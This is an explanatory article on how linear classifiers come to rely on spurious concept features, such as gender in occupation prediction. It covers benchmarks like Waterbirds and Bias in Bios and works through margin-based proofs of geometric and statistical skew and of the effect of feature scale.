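# When a classifier relies on a correlated concept: spurious features in learned representations

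## What it means for a classifier to rely on a concept feature

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input, such as an occupation to a biography or a species to a photograph. Many classifiers have two parts. An encoder, usually a large neural network already trained for another purpose, turns the input into a vector of numbers called the representation. A main-task classifier, usually a linear one, then predicts the label from that vector. The representation also contains information about other properties of the input, called concepts. If a concept was correlated with the label in the training data, the main-task classifier may predict the label partly from the concept. Researchers call this correlation spurious if it need not hold where people use the classifier.

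Occupation and gender are a much-studied case. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. The first sentence of each biography states the occupation ("Nancy Lee is a registered nurse"), so they removed it and predicted from the rest. In one version, the encoder only averaged the biography's word vectors, and the main-task classifier was a logistic regression on that average. The average includes the vectors for "hospital" and "surgery", but also those for "she" and "Nancy". The task feature is the part of the representation tied to the occupation itself, and the concept feature is the part that changes when "she" becomes "he".

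Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, define a concept feature by an intervention. Write h for the encoder, x for the input and z = h(x) for the representation. The coordinate z_j is a concept feature if changing the concept, along with whatever in x follows from it, changes z_j. A correlation between z_j and the concept does not make z_j a concept feature. For example, suppose the concept is gender and a coordinate responds to "surgical residency". In a sample where most surgeons are men, that coordinate will be higher on average for men, but changing "he" to "she" in a surgeon's biography does not change it, so it is a task feature.

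The definition applies to whole coordinates, so a coordinate that responds to both gender and surgical vocabulary counts as a concept feature. For their proofs, Kumar and colleagues assume that no coordinate is mixed in this way and write z = [z_m, z_p], with the task features in one block and the concept features in the other. "Changing the concept" can also mean different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles, and they point out that this differs from asking what the classifier would predict if the person had been of the other gender, since much else in the biography might then differ too.

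### Decodable, used, harmful

People who say that a classifier "has a gender problem" may mean that gender can be decoded from the representation, that the classifier uses gender, or that this use causes harm. Each claim needs separate evidence, and *Bias in Bios* provides some for all three.

To test whether gender was decodable, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words such as "he", "her" and "Mrs", then trained a concept probe, a classifier that predicts the concept instead of the task label. Their sample had equally many men and women in each of 21 occupations, so guessing would score 50%. The probe reached 65.5% on a bag-of-words representation (a list of which words occur) and 68.2% with a recurrent network. To test whether occupation classifiers used gender, they took the ones trained with the gendered words included and swapped those words in the test biographies. The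 predicted occupation changed for 12.2% of biographies with averaged word vectors, 5.5% with bag-of-words and 4.6% with the recurrent network. The bag-of-words classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. As a result, women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 11.6% of those it identified. This could harm female surgeons, because a recruiter who searched with the classifier would see a pool even more male than the profession.

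A classifier may not use a concept that can be decoded from its representation. Su and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* with a simple example. Let the representation be the pair (M, Z), where M is the concept and Z is independent of it, and let the classifier output the sign of Z. A probe that returns the first coordinate recovers M without error, yet no intervention on M changes the classifier's output.

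A trained network's representation can also encode a concept that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from one such network's representation with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When they trained the same type of network on the full dataset starting from random vectors, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Since most encoders are now pretrained, we should expect probes to decode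 a lot of information that the main-task classifier doesn't use.

A correlation in the training data does not show that a classifier relies on the correlated feature. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten such surface cues by having a language model remove each one while keeping the meaning, then measuring whether predictions changed. A classifier built on the language encoder BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, while one built on RoBERTa and trained on the same data relied on six. The RoBERTa classifier did not rely on cues for contradiction that the BERT classifier used. On sentiment classification, the procedure found no exploited cues.

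Here, a classifier relies on a concept feature if its output changes when the concept feature changes and the task feature stays fixed. A classifier is clean if it does not use the concept feature. High accuracy does not rule out reliance, and *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why with a toy example. Let the label T and the concept N each be 0 or 1, and compare the score T with the score T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. The second score is at least 1 when T = 1 and at most α when T = 0. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives, but only the second changes when N changes and T does not.

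Harm, measured as a gap in accuracy between men and women, is also an unreliable sign that a classifier uses gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their recurrent network put some attention weight on the word "women" even for occupations where it classified men and women about equally well. Attention weights are only a hint of use, but a classifier can depend on gender without showing a gap in accuracy. A gap can also appear without that dependence. Female surgeons may have different specialities from male surgeons, or describe their work differently, so even a classifier that ignores gender could do better on the men.

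### Correlation level, groups and worst-group accuracy

Experimenters vary the strength of the correlation between label and concept more than any other quantity. Kumar and colleagues code the label y_m and the concept y_p as −1 or +1 and define the correlation level as κ = Pr(y_m · y_p > 0), the share of examples in which the two agree. It ranges from 0.5, where they are uncorrelated, to 1, where either one determines the other.

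Klein varied the same quantity, κ, in a modern version of the biography case. He trained linear classifiers to tell surgeons from nurses using the representations of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, then had a language model switch only the gender in the biographies. At κ = 0.9, nearly all the Qwen classifiers were close to perfect on held-out data, yet the switch moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the distance between the average surgeon's score and the average nurse's. At κ = 0.5, the net shift stayed within 8% in either direction. A level of 0.9 is realistic, since 85% of the surgeons in the biographies are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

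The correlation that matters is the one in the classifier's own training set. In ordinary Amazon reviews, first-person words appear in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones. When Klein resampled the reviews to κ = 0.9, adding or removing a first-person reference shifted the sentiment scores of the best Qwen classifiers by 11% to 22% of the distance between the classes.

With a binary label and a binary concept there are four groups of examples. The majority groups follow the correlation and the minority groups break it. Most experiments on the subject draw on a handful of datasets:

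- Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, the concept is water or land behind the bird.
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is blond hair or not, the concept is gender, and blond men are scarce.
- MultiNLI, the sentence pairs described above, with the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence as the concept.
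- CivilComments, online comments that people have marked as toxic or not. The concept is the mention of a demographic identity such as a race or religion.
- Bias in Bios, the biographies, with occupation as the label and gender as the concept.

Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. The group counts for the training images, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list them, are these:

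| Waterbirds group | Type | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | majority | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | minority | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | minority | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | majority | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A classifier whose output depends only on the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, which is 95%, but gets every image in the two minority groups wrong. A classifier that errs on 5% of the images in every group has the same average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where a classifier does worst, is 0% for the first classifier and 95% for the second.

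Real networks have come close to the bad case. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned the image network ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for one pass through the data, and it reached 93.8% accuracy on average but only 6.7% in the worst group. Their averages weight the groups by their share of the training set. When trained until it fitted every training image, including those from minority groups, the network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI with BERT.

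These numbers are from 2019, and newer encoders may behave differently. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped Waterbirds from its evaluation because the three image encoders it tested, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the background correlation. The paper does not explain why. A Waterbirds failure in an older network is therefore weak evidence that a current model will fail too.

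Both measures can mislead. κ is easy to interpret only when the label and the concept are each split about evenly. In CelebA, the group sizes that Hill and colleagues give yield κ = 0.55 if "blond and female" and "not blond and male" count as agreement. That looks like almost no correlation, yet 24% of the women and only 2% of the men are blond. Worst-group accuracy can be low because a group is rare or hard to classify, even when the classifier does not rely on the concept, which is one reason researchers also use more direct tests.

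### The linear classifier and its margin

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the representation z by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b to get a score s = w · z + b. The sign of s is the predicted label, and the points where s = 0 form a flat boundary between the classes. Splitting the representation as above gives s = w_m · z_m + w_p · z_p + b. The classifier is clean exactly when the weights w_p on the concept features are zero.

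Training usually picks the weights by minimising the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is the true label coded as −1 or +1 and s is the score. The loss is 0.69 for an example on the boundary. On the correct side, it falls to 0.13 at a score of magnitude 2 and to less than 0.01 at magnitude 5. On the wrong side, it is 2.13 at magnitude 2. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps adjusting the weights even after every example is on the correct side, mostly in response to the examples nearest the boundary.

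The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, and the max-margin classifier makes this distance as large as possible. When a flat boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the plain logistic loss gradually turns towards the max-margin classifier. Theorists rely on this fact because the max-margin classifier is much easier to analyze than a classifier partway through training. Kumar and colleagues use this approach to prove that a non-zero w_p can widen the margin even when z_m alone separates the classes.

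Convergence is very slow, however. In the worst case, the error in direction after t steps shrinks like log log t / log t. Hill and colleagues checked this in last-layer retraining, which keeps the encoder fixed and fits a new final linear layer on held-out data. The new layer had not converged after ten times the usual number of steps. A theorem about the max-margin classifier therefore describes a limit that classifiers trained in practice may not be close to.

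### When using a correlated concept is legitimate

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers on the subject and finds a causal definition in 12. Far more call a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is not one a human would use (53). A paper could fall into more than one category.

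Whether a feature causes the outcome is a poor test of whether a model should be allowed to use it. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. The phase of the moon drives both, so a model might predict tides fairly well from moonlight, even though moonlight does not cause them. There would be no need to remove that feature. Using a correlated concept is legitimate only when the correlation is stable and the use is acceptable.

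Stability is a matter of whether the correlation holds where the classifier will work. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as an alternative way of drawing the line: correlations that hold in both training and use count as causal, and those that vary count as spurious. (The moonlight example suggests that "causal" is too strong a word for the first kind.)

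Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, trace unstable correlations to two sources. One is a common cause whose distribution changes. For example, book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and the share of book reviews may change. The other is selection. Suppose the training data include only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films gather that many. Genre then predicts the rating in the training data, but the association weakens or vanishes when the system rates all films. Data collection also created the link between negation words and contradictions in MultiNLI, through the way paid crowdworkers wrote the sentences.

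A claim that a correlation is stable needs to specify the conditions across which it is stable. Bell and Wang complain that papers rarely specify them, and they are right that no correlation holds under every conceivable change of data. Veitch and colleagues leave the judgment to the analyst of the particular application.

Whether the reliance is acceptable is a separate question, and the biographies illustrate it more clearly. The association between being a surgeon and being a man may well persist in next year's biographies, but a recruiting tool still should not rate a woman lower because of it. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a concept if changing the concept, with all else equal, would not change the output. When the concept is a protected attribute such as sex or race, this condition coincides with what the fairness literature calls counterfactual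 fairness. By that standard, relying on a protected attribute is a fault even if accuracy is equal across groups and the correlation never shifts. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, the explicit signals of gender, overall accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps between men and women shrank, but remained large for some occupations.

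## Proofs that a linear classifier can use a concept feature it does not need

The occupation classifiers used names and pronouns that added little to their accuracy. Several theorists have worked out why training gives weight to such features. The reason is simple when the task feature doesn't fully determine the label, but less obvious when the task feature alone gives 100% accuracy. Most of the mathematics concerns the second case.

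### When the task feature predicts the label only partly

Let the task feature z_m and the concept feature z_p each be a single number, equal to the label y (−1 or +1) plus independent Gaussian noise. Write σ_m and σ_p for the standard deviations of the noise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that the most accurate classifier for such data has to use both features. It weights each by its reliability and predicts the sign of z_m/σ_m² + z_p/σ_p². (The paper prints σ where σ² belongs.)

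If σ_m = 1 and σ_p = 2, the concept's weight is a quarter of the task feature's. This classifier is right 86.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the clean one. If the link between concept and label later reverses, its accuracy drops to 74.9%, while the clean classifier stays at 84.1%. More training data would not remove the reliance, because the concept reduces errors on data like the training data. A better task feature would reduce it, because the concept's relative weight shrinks towards zero as σ_m does.

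Using the concept can raise a classifier's average accuracy while making it wrong on more than half of minority examples. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) includes a simulation in which each example has 100 very noisy task coordinates and 100 much cleaner concept coordinates. A classifier that uses only the task coordinates can predict the label correctly at most 84% of the time. The concept coordinates identify the concept almost without error, and the concept agrees with the label in 90% of examples (κ = 0.9). A classifier that combines both sets of coordinates optimally gets 98% of majority examples right but only 46% of minority examples, for an average of 93%.

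Sagawa and colleagues weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally, which left the concept with no information about the label in the weighted data. A small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%. Models large enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error of about 55%, although they did very well on new majority examples. They had used the concept to classify the majority and used noise to memorise the minority training examples. When the researchers replaced the concept signal with noise, larger models no longer did worse. So the large models had kept using the concept even when it no longer improved accuracy on the weighted data.

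### The four-point dataset

In many tasks, the input determines the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds, and hair colour determines it in CelebA. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this setting as one of the most canonical. A classifier could fit such data perfectly without using the correlated concept, so any reliance on that concept needs another explanation.

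To find one, Nagarajan and colleagues ruled out the complications that earlier theories had depended on. They considered only tasks that satisfy five conditions:

- The task features separate the classes perfectly with a flat boundary.
- The task features have the same distribution in training and in use.
- Given the label, the task features and the concept are independent.
- The concept feature takes just two values in training.
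- The concept feature has a coordinate of its own.

Dropping any of these makes failure easy to produce. For instance, suppose many concept coordinates each agree with the label slightly more than half the time. With enough of them, their sum separates the training data perfectly, and the max-margin classifier gives that sum some weight.

The simplest dataset that meets all five conditions has one task feature and one concept feature. The task value is always y. The concept value is y with probability κ and −y otherwise. Every example is one of four (task value, concept value) points: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for the majority groups, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the minority groups.

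A vertical boundary through the origin uses only the task feature and is at distance 1 from all four points. Tilting it to use the concept feature too moves it away from two of the points and closer to the other two, so the margin shrinks. The max-margin classifier is therefore clean. This holds at both κ = 0.6 and κ = 0.999, because the margin depends on where the points are, not on how many examples are at each. The boundary changes only at κ = 1, when the minority points disappear and the max-margin classifier gives both features equal weight.

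The dataset has a strong correlation and two minority groups, like the standard benchmarks, but the max-margin classifier does not use the concept. This result is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of spurious correlations.

### Geometric skew

The result no longer holds if the minority points move farther from the boundary, to task value 2y and concept value −y, while the majority points stay at task value y and concept value y. The task feature still separates the classes perfectly.

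The clean classifier has weights (w_m, w_p) = (1, 0) for task and concept. The majority points are at distance 1 from its boundary and the minority points at distance 2, so its margin is 1. Because the minority points are farther away, tilting the boundary towards them can increase the margin by moving it away from the majority points. The best tilt makes all four distances equal. This requires w_m + w_p = 1 for the majority and 2w_m − w_p = 1 for the minority, which gives weights of (2/3, 1/3) and a margin of about 1.34.

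Both classifiers fit the training data without error. But consider a new minority example with task value 0.4y and concept value −y. The clean classifier's score is 0.4y, which has the right sign. The max-margin classifier's score is (2/3)(0.4y) − (1/3)y, or about −0.07y, which has the wrong one. The amount of reliance depends on how much room the minority points have:

| Task value of minority training points | Max-margin weights (task, concept) | Margin | New minority examples go wrong below a task value of |
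|---|---|---|---|
| y | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5y | (0.80, 0.20) | 1.21 | 0.25y |
| 2y | (0.67, 0.33) | 1.34 | 0.5y |
| 3y | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.41 | y |

The concept gets the usual positive weight only if the minority points are farther from the boundary than the majority points. If they are closer, the weight is negative. At a minority task value of 0.5y, for example, the weights are (4/3, −1/3), so the classifier uses the concept against the direction of the correlation.

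Nagarajan and colleagues turned this into a general bound. If the weights are scaled so that the nearest training point has a score of magnitude 1, the margin is 1 divided by the length of the weight vector, so the max-margin classifier has the shortest weight vector. Let M be the length needed to fit all the training points with the task features alone, and let m be the length needed to fit just the minority points. In the worked example, M = 1 and m = 1/2. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two lengths a geometric skew and measure it by the ratio r = m/M.

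Suppose the concept takes the values −1 and +1. One way to fit the data is to give the concept a weight of 1. That takes care of the majority points but lowers the score of every minority point by 1, so the task weights have to supply 2 on the minority points, at a length of about 2m. A classifier with a smaller concept weight w_p has to get at least 1 − w_p from the task features on every point, which takes a length of (1 − w_p)M. If that is more than about 2m, the first option is shorter. The max-margin classifier's w_p must therefore be at least roughly 1 − 2r. (The theorem in the paper gives a weaker bound, 1 − 2√r, and both versions leave out a correction that is small when M is large.)

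The weight w_p also has an upper bound. A positive w_p lowers the minority scores, so the task features must supply 1 + w_p on those points, which requires a length of (1 + w_p)m. Since the clean solution is available at length M, w_p can be at most 1/r − 1. When the minority points are as hard to fit as the full dataset, r is 1 and the concept gets no weight. When they are very easy to fit, w_p is close to 1, and reversing the concept can turn a score of 1 into −1. The bounds are not intended to be numerically tight, and they allow a wide range for moderate values of r.

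The argument matters in practice only if m is small for the minority points. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that M grows with training set size on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They did not prove that M has to grow, but suspected that it does because larger samples include more unusual examples. A minority group is a small dataset, so its m should be small.

Puli and colleagues give a mechanism for high-dimensional representations. Suppose the representation has d coordinates of pure noise besides the task and concept features, and each noise coordinate has a weight proportional to the sum, over the minority training points, of the label times that point's noise in that coordinate. Each minority point's own noise then contributes an amount proportional to d to its score. For a majority point, the products of weight and noise are negative as often as positive,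 and their sum is of order √d. When d is large, these weights can raise the scores of all the minority points while barely changing those of the majority.

The weights needed to lift k points this way have a length of about √(k/d). If d is large enough, fitting 50 minority points takes less than a quarter of the length needed to fit 1,000. The minority training points then behave like those at 2y in the worked example. New minority examples have different noise, so these weights don't lift them, and the concept pushes the classifier toward the wrong label.

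In a simulation, Puli and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples with 300 coordinates and κ = 0.9. One coordinate, the task feature, exactly equalled the label. Logistic regression fitted all the training examples but was right on only about 30% of new minority examples, compared with about 90% of new majority examples. There were fewer coordinates than examples, so excess parameters cannot fully explain this failure. The concept had ten times the scale of the task feature, which matters because the max-margin objective favours directions in which the data vary a lot, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*.

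Puli and colleagues also prove that the failure depends on allowing scores to differ in magnitude across training points. The max-margin classifier must give every point a score of at least 1 in the right direction, but it can give some points much larger scores. In their setting with fewer coordinates than examples, a linear classifier that gives every training point a score of the same magnitude must put all its weight on the task feature.

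Nagarajan and colleagues tested the geometric account on an MNIST task, separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They passed each image through 50,000 random features, enough to make the classes linearly separable, and added a two-valued concept. They raised κ from 0.5 to 1 in training and completely reversed the correlation at test time. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as κ rose. It also dropped in a two-class CIFAR-10 version.

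One test used ordinary tabular data, with features such as height, weight and habits, to separate people with lower and higher levels of obesity. In the original data, public transport use was nearly uncorrelated with the label. The max-margin classifier gave it a weight of 0.008, as a fraction of the length of the weight vector, and got every test example right. The researchers then drew a biased training set in which public transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The weight rose to 0.12, and accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the two agreed and 57.2% where they disagreed. The researchers also checked that M grew with the number of training points in these data, as the theory requires.

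A weight of 0.12 looks harmless, but accuracy on the minority examples was not far above a coin flip. (The biased set may also have weakened the classifier in other ways, since it contained so few minority examples to learn from.)

### Statistical skew

The four-point dataset has no geometric skew, so its max-margin classifier does not rely on the spurious concept. But a classifier trained from zero weights for a finite time still relies on it. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to statistical skew, meaning that the dataset has more majority examples than minority ones.

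The reliance begins at the first gradient step. When all the weights are zero, every example has the same loss, so the step moves the weights along the average of y times the features. That average is 1 for the task feature and κ − (1 − κ) = 2κ − 1 for the concept feature. With 90% agreement, the concept therefore gets 0.8 of the task feature's weight. The same factor appears in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), where a network fits the concept first if the concept's strength times that factor exceeds the task feature's strength.

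Later steps correct this very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues solve the case exactly for the exponential loss, e^(−ys), which behaves much like the logistic loss. If training consists of infinitely small steps and t is the time elapsed, then

w_m + w_p = ln(1 + 2κt)

w_m − w_p = ln(1 + 2(1 − κ)t)

The first line tracks the score of the majority points and the second that of the minority points. Dividing w_p by w_m gives the relative weight of the concept:

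| Training time t | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Time t here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001, reaching t = 1,000 takes about a million steps.

At κ = 0.9, the concept's weight rises towards a ceiling of about 1.1, half the logarithm of 0.9/0.1, and stays near it. It never shrinks, so the ratio falls only because the task feature's weight keeps growing, roughly like the logarithm of t. By the time the ratio has fallen, the loss and its gradients are tiny on every example, so the weights change very slowly.

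For higher-dimensional tasks, the authors prove a rate. They assume the five conditions above and that the task features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups, which rules out geometric skew. The concept's contribution to the score, divided by that of the task features, then lies between constant multiples of

ln[(1 + κ) / (1 + √(κ(1 − κ)))] / ln t and ln[κ / (1 − κ)] / ln t.

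Both expressions are zero at κ = 0.5 and grow with κ. They go to zero as training continues, but only as fast as 1/ln t.

This reliance never causes an error on the four-point data. The task feature's weight is always larger than the concept feature's, so the classifier gets even the minority points right from the start. Statistical skew can cause errors when new examples have weaker task values or stronger concept values than those in training. At κ = 0.9 and t = 1,000, the classifier gets a new minority example wrong only if its task value is below 0.17y.

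To see whether statistical skew affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues separated it from geometric skew. They took a set of images and made one copy in which an added concept agreed with the label and another in which it disagreed. The combined set had neither kind of skew. They then duplicated examples in which the concept agreed with the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates change the counts but not the positions of the points, so any extra reliance on the concept must come from statistical skew.

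The MNIST version had 60,000 balanced examples before duplication and 330,000 after. The concept was an extra image channel whose pixels were either all on or all off, and the classifier was a small fully connected network. The CIFAR-10 version used coloured lines as the concept and a ResNet as the classifier, with 50,000 examples before duplication and 455,000 after. In both cases, the network trained on the duplicated data was more vulnerable to changes in the concept's strength or its correlation with the label. The CIFAR-10 network trained on balanced data was not completely robust either. The researchers suspect further causes, specific to how neural networks learn, that neither skew covers.

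The two skews need different remedies. Copying minority examples until the groups are balanced removes the statistical skew, but it leaves any geometric skew in place because the copies are at the same points as the originals. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that large models still failed on the minority after reweighting. For geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues propose scaling down the minority points' margins during training so that those points no longer have excess margin. This requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

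### A condition on the nearest training points

Kumar and colleagues prove a result with fewer assumptions. The concept feature can take any values and need not be independent of the task features given the label, and the length M need not grow with the dataset. The result depends on the margin points, which are the training points nearest to the boundary of the best clean classifier.

Their lemma for the main-task classifier (Lemma B.1) makes these assumptions:

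- The encoder is frozen, and no coordinate mixes task and concept features.
- The task features alone separate the two labels perfectly with a flat boundary.
- The representation is centred on zero, so the classifier needs no constant term.
- On the margin points of the best clean classifier, the concept features alone also separate the two labels.

The max-margin classifier therefore has w_p ≠ 0, even if the concept features are useless for predicting the label on all the other training points.

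The proof tilts the clean classifier by reducing its task weights slightly and adding weight along a concept direction that separates the margin points, while keeping the length of the weight vector fixed. For a tilt by a small angle θ, the task part of each margin point's score shrinks by a fraction of about θ²/2, while the concept part adds an amount proportional to θ. For small enough θ the gain is larger than the loss, so every margin point ends up farther from the boundary. Other training points may end up closer to it, but they started farther out, and a small enough tilt keeps them beyond the old margin. The tilted classifier therefore has a larger margin than the best clean one.

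In the worked example with minority points at 2y, the margin points of the clean classifier are the two majority points. The concept separates them, so the lemma applies. A tilt of 10 degrees increases the majority points' distance to the boundary from 1 to 1.16 and decreases the minority points' distance from 2 to 1.80. In the four-point dataset, all four points are margin points and the concept cannot separate them by label, so the lemma does not apply.

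Lemma 3.1 is the corresponding result for a concept probe, with the roles of the concept and task features swapped. Suppose the concept features predict the concept perfectly, and the task features separate the two concept values on the margin points of the best probe that uses only concept features. A max-margin probe will then use task features as well. For example, a probe for gender could put weight on occupation even though gender words alone would give it perfect accuracy. Removing what a probe has found can therefore damage the task features.

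The condition on the margin points is sufficient in general. Kumar and colleagues prove that it is also necessary when the fully predictive feature (the task feature for a main-task classifier, the concept feature for a probe) is a single number. In the main-task case, the max-margin classifier's weight vector has a fixed length, so putting weight on the concept leaves less for the task feature. With only one task feature, this shrinks the task part of the score at every margin point. The concept must compensate at each of these points, which it can do only if it separates them by label.

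With two or more task features this reasoning fails, because the classifier can also change the relative weights of those features. Suppose examples with y = 1 lie at task values (1, −1) with concept value 1, or at task values (1, 2) with concept value −1, and that examples with y = −1 are their mirror images. The best clean classifier uses only the first task feature, and all the points are margin points. The concept doesn't separate them, since it agrees with the label at only half the positions. Yet the max-margin weights are about 0.93 and 0.14 for the task features and 0.21 for the concept, so failing the condition doesn't guarantee a clean classifier.

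The lemma also does not establish how large w_p is, so a weight too small to change any prediction would satisfy it. Nagarajan and colleagues bound the weight's size, but only under their stricter assumptions.

### Frozen encoders, separate features and endless training

None of these proofs establishes that a particular trained classifier relies on a concept. They concern idealised representations, and each idealisation leaves something out.

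One assumption is that task and concept features occupy separate coordinates. Suppose instead that the representation is (z_m, z_m + z_p), where z_m = y and z_p is −0.5 or 0.5. The second coordinate always has the same sign as the label, so the max-margin classifier uses it to widen the margin. The weights are (0.8, 0.4), and the score is 1.2z_m + 0.4z_p. The classifier therefore relies on the concept even when the concept is uncorrelated with the label, and a large enough change in z_p will flip its prediction.

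Nagarajan and colleagues produced this failure in a ResNet. They added a line to the third colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class. Making the line brighter at test time reduced accuracy by at least 27%. When they blanked out the rest of that channel, so that the line no longer overlapped with a copy of the image, brightening it did not reduce accuracy. The lemmas assume separate coordinates, which is a favourable case, so a real encoder may create reliance that they do not cover.

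Another idealisation is the frozen encoder, which suits a linear classifier trained on top of a finished network. When the encoder trains at the same time, the concept may affect which features develop. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network that has to learn its own features for a task no linear classifier can solve. The paper proves that when a linear concept feature is also correlated with the label, an amount of data that would otherwise be enough to learn the task is not enough. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a frozen encoder and drop the assumption in their experiments.

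The max-margin results also hold only in the limit of infinite training. A classifier trained for a finite time, or with a penalty on large weights, may rely on the concept more or less than the max-margin classifier does. Statistical skew is one case in which it relies on the concept more.

Finally, the harder case assumes that the task features separate the classes perfectly in the representation. This may not hold even if the bird's body determines the label in a photograph. An encoder trained for another purpose may represent the bird less precisely than the background, and then using the background concept improves accuracy on data like the training set, as in the simple Gaussian case.

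## Proofs about feature scale, dimension and order of learning

In the worked examples so far, the concept feature was about as large as the task feature, but features in a real representation vary widely in size. Training keeps a linear classifier's weights small, so the classifier can easily rely on a large concept feature, which needs only a small weight to change the score a lot.

### Why a large feature is cheap

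Take the example in which majority points have task value y and minority points have task value 2y, and let the concept value be By for the majority and −By for the minority. As before, the max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that fits the training points, so it minimises w_m² + w_p² subject to two constraints:

w_m + B·w_p ≥ 1 (majority)

2w_m − B·w_p ≥ 1 (minority)

With the majority constraint alone, the shortest solution is w_m = 1/(1 + B²) and w_p = B/(1 + B²). The concept then contributes B·w_p = B²/(1 + B²) to a majority point's score of 1. This solution also satisfies the minority constraint if B² ≤ 0.5. For larger B, both constraints hold with equality, so w_m = 2/3 and B·w_p = 1/3 regardless of B.

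| Concept size B | Task weight | Concept weight | Concept's contribution to a majority score | New minority examples go wrong below a task value of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01y |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25y |
| 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.5y |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5y |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.5y |

As B increases from 0.71 to 10, the concept's weight falls from 0.47 to 0.03, but the classifier relies on the concept just as much. A small weight is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies little on a concept, unless we also know the feature's scale.

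The contribution stops at 1/3 because a larger one would push the minority points' scores below 1. The classifier has no other easy way to raise those scores when there are only two coordinates, but it does when there are many, and feature scale then matters more.

Holstege and colleagues derive the preference for large features in general. They start from the covariance matrix of the centred representation. Its eigenvectors are uncorrelated directions in the data, and its eigenvalues λ_k are the variances along them. Divide each example's position along direction k by the standard deviation √λ_k, and multiply the classifier's weight on that direction by √λ_k to get v_k. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, and v_k is the standard deviation of what direction k adds to the score. In these whitened coordinates, the squared length of the weight vector is

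‖w‖² = Σ v_k² / λ_k.

The max-margin classifier minimises this sum while keeping every training score at 1 or more. A direction with 25 times the variance can contribute as much to the score while adding only 1/25 as much to the sum.

L2 regularisation has the same effect because it adds a multiple of the same sum, ‖w‖², to the training loss. The preference for large features therefore also applies to ordinary regularised classifiers, which may be far from the max-margin limit.

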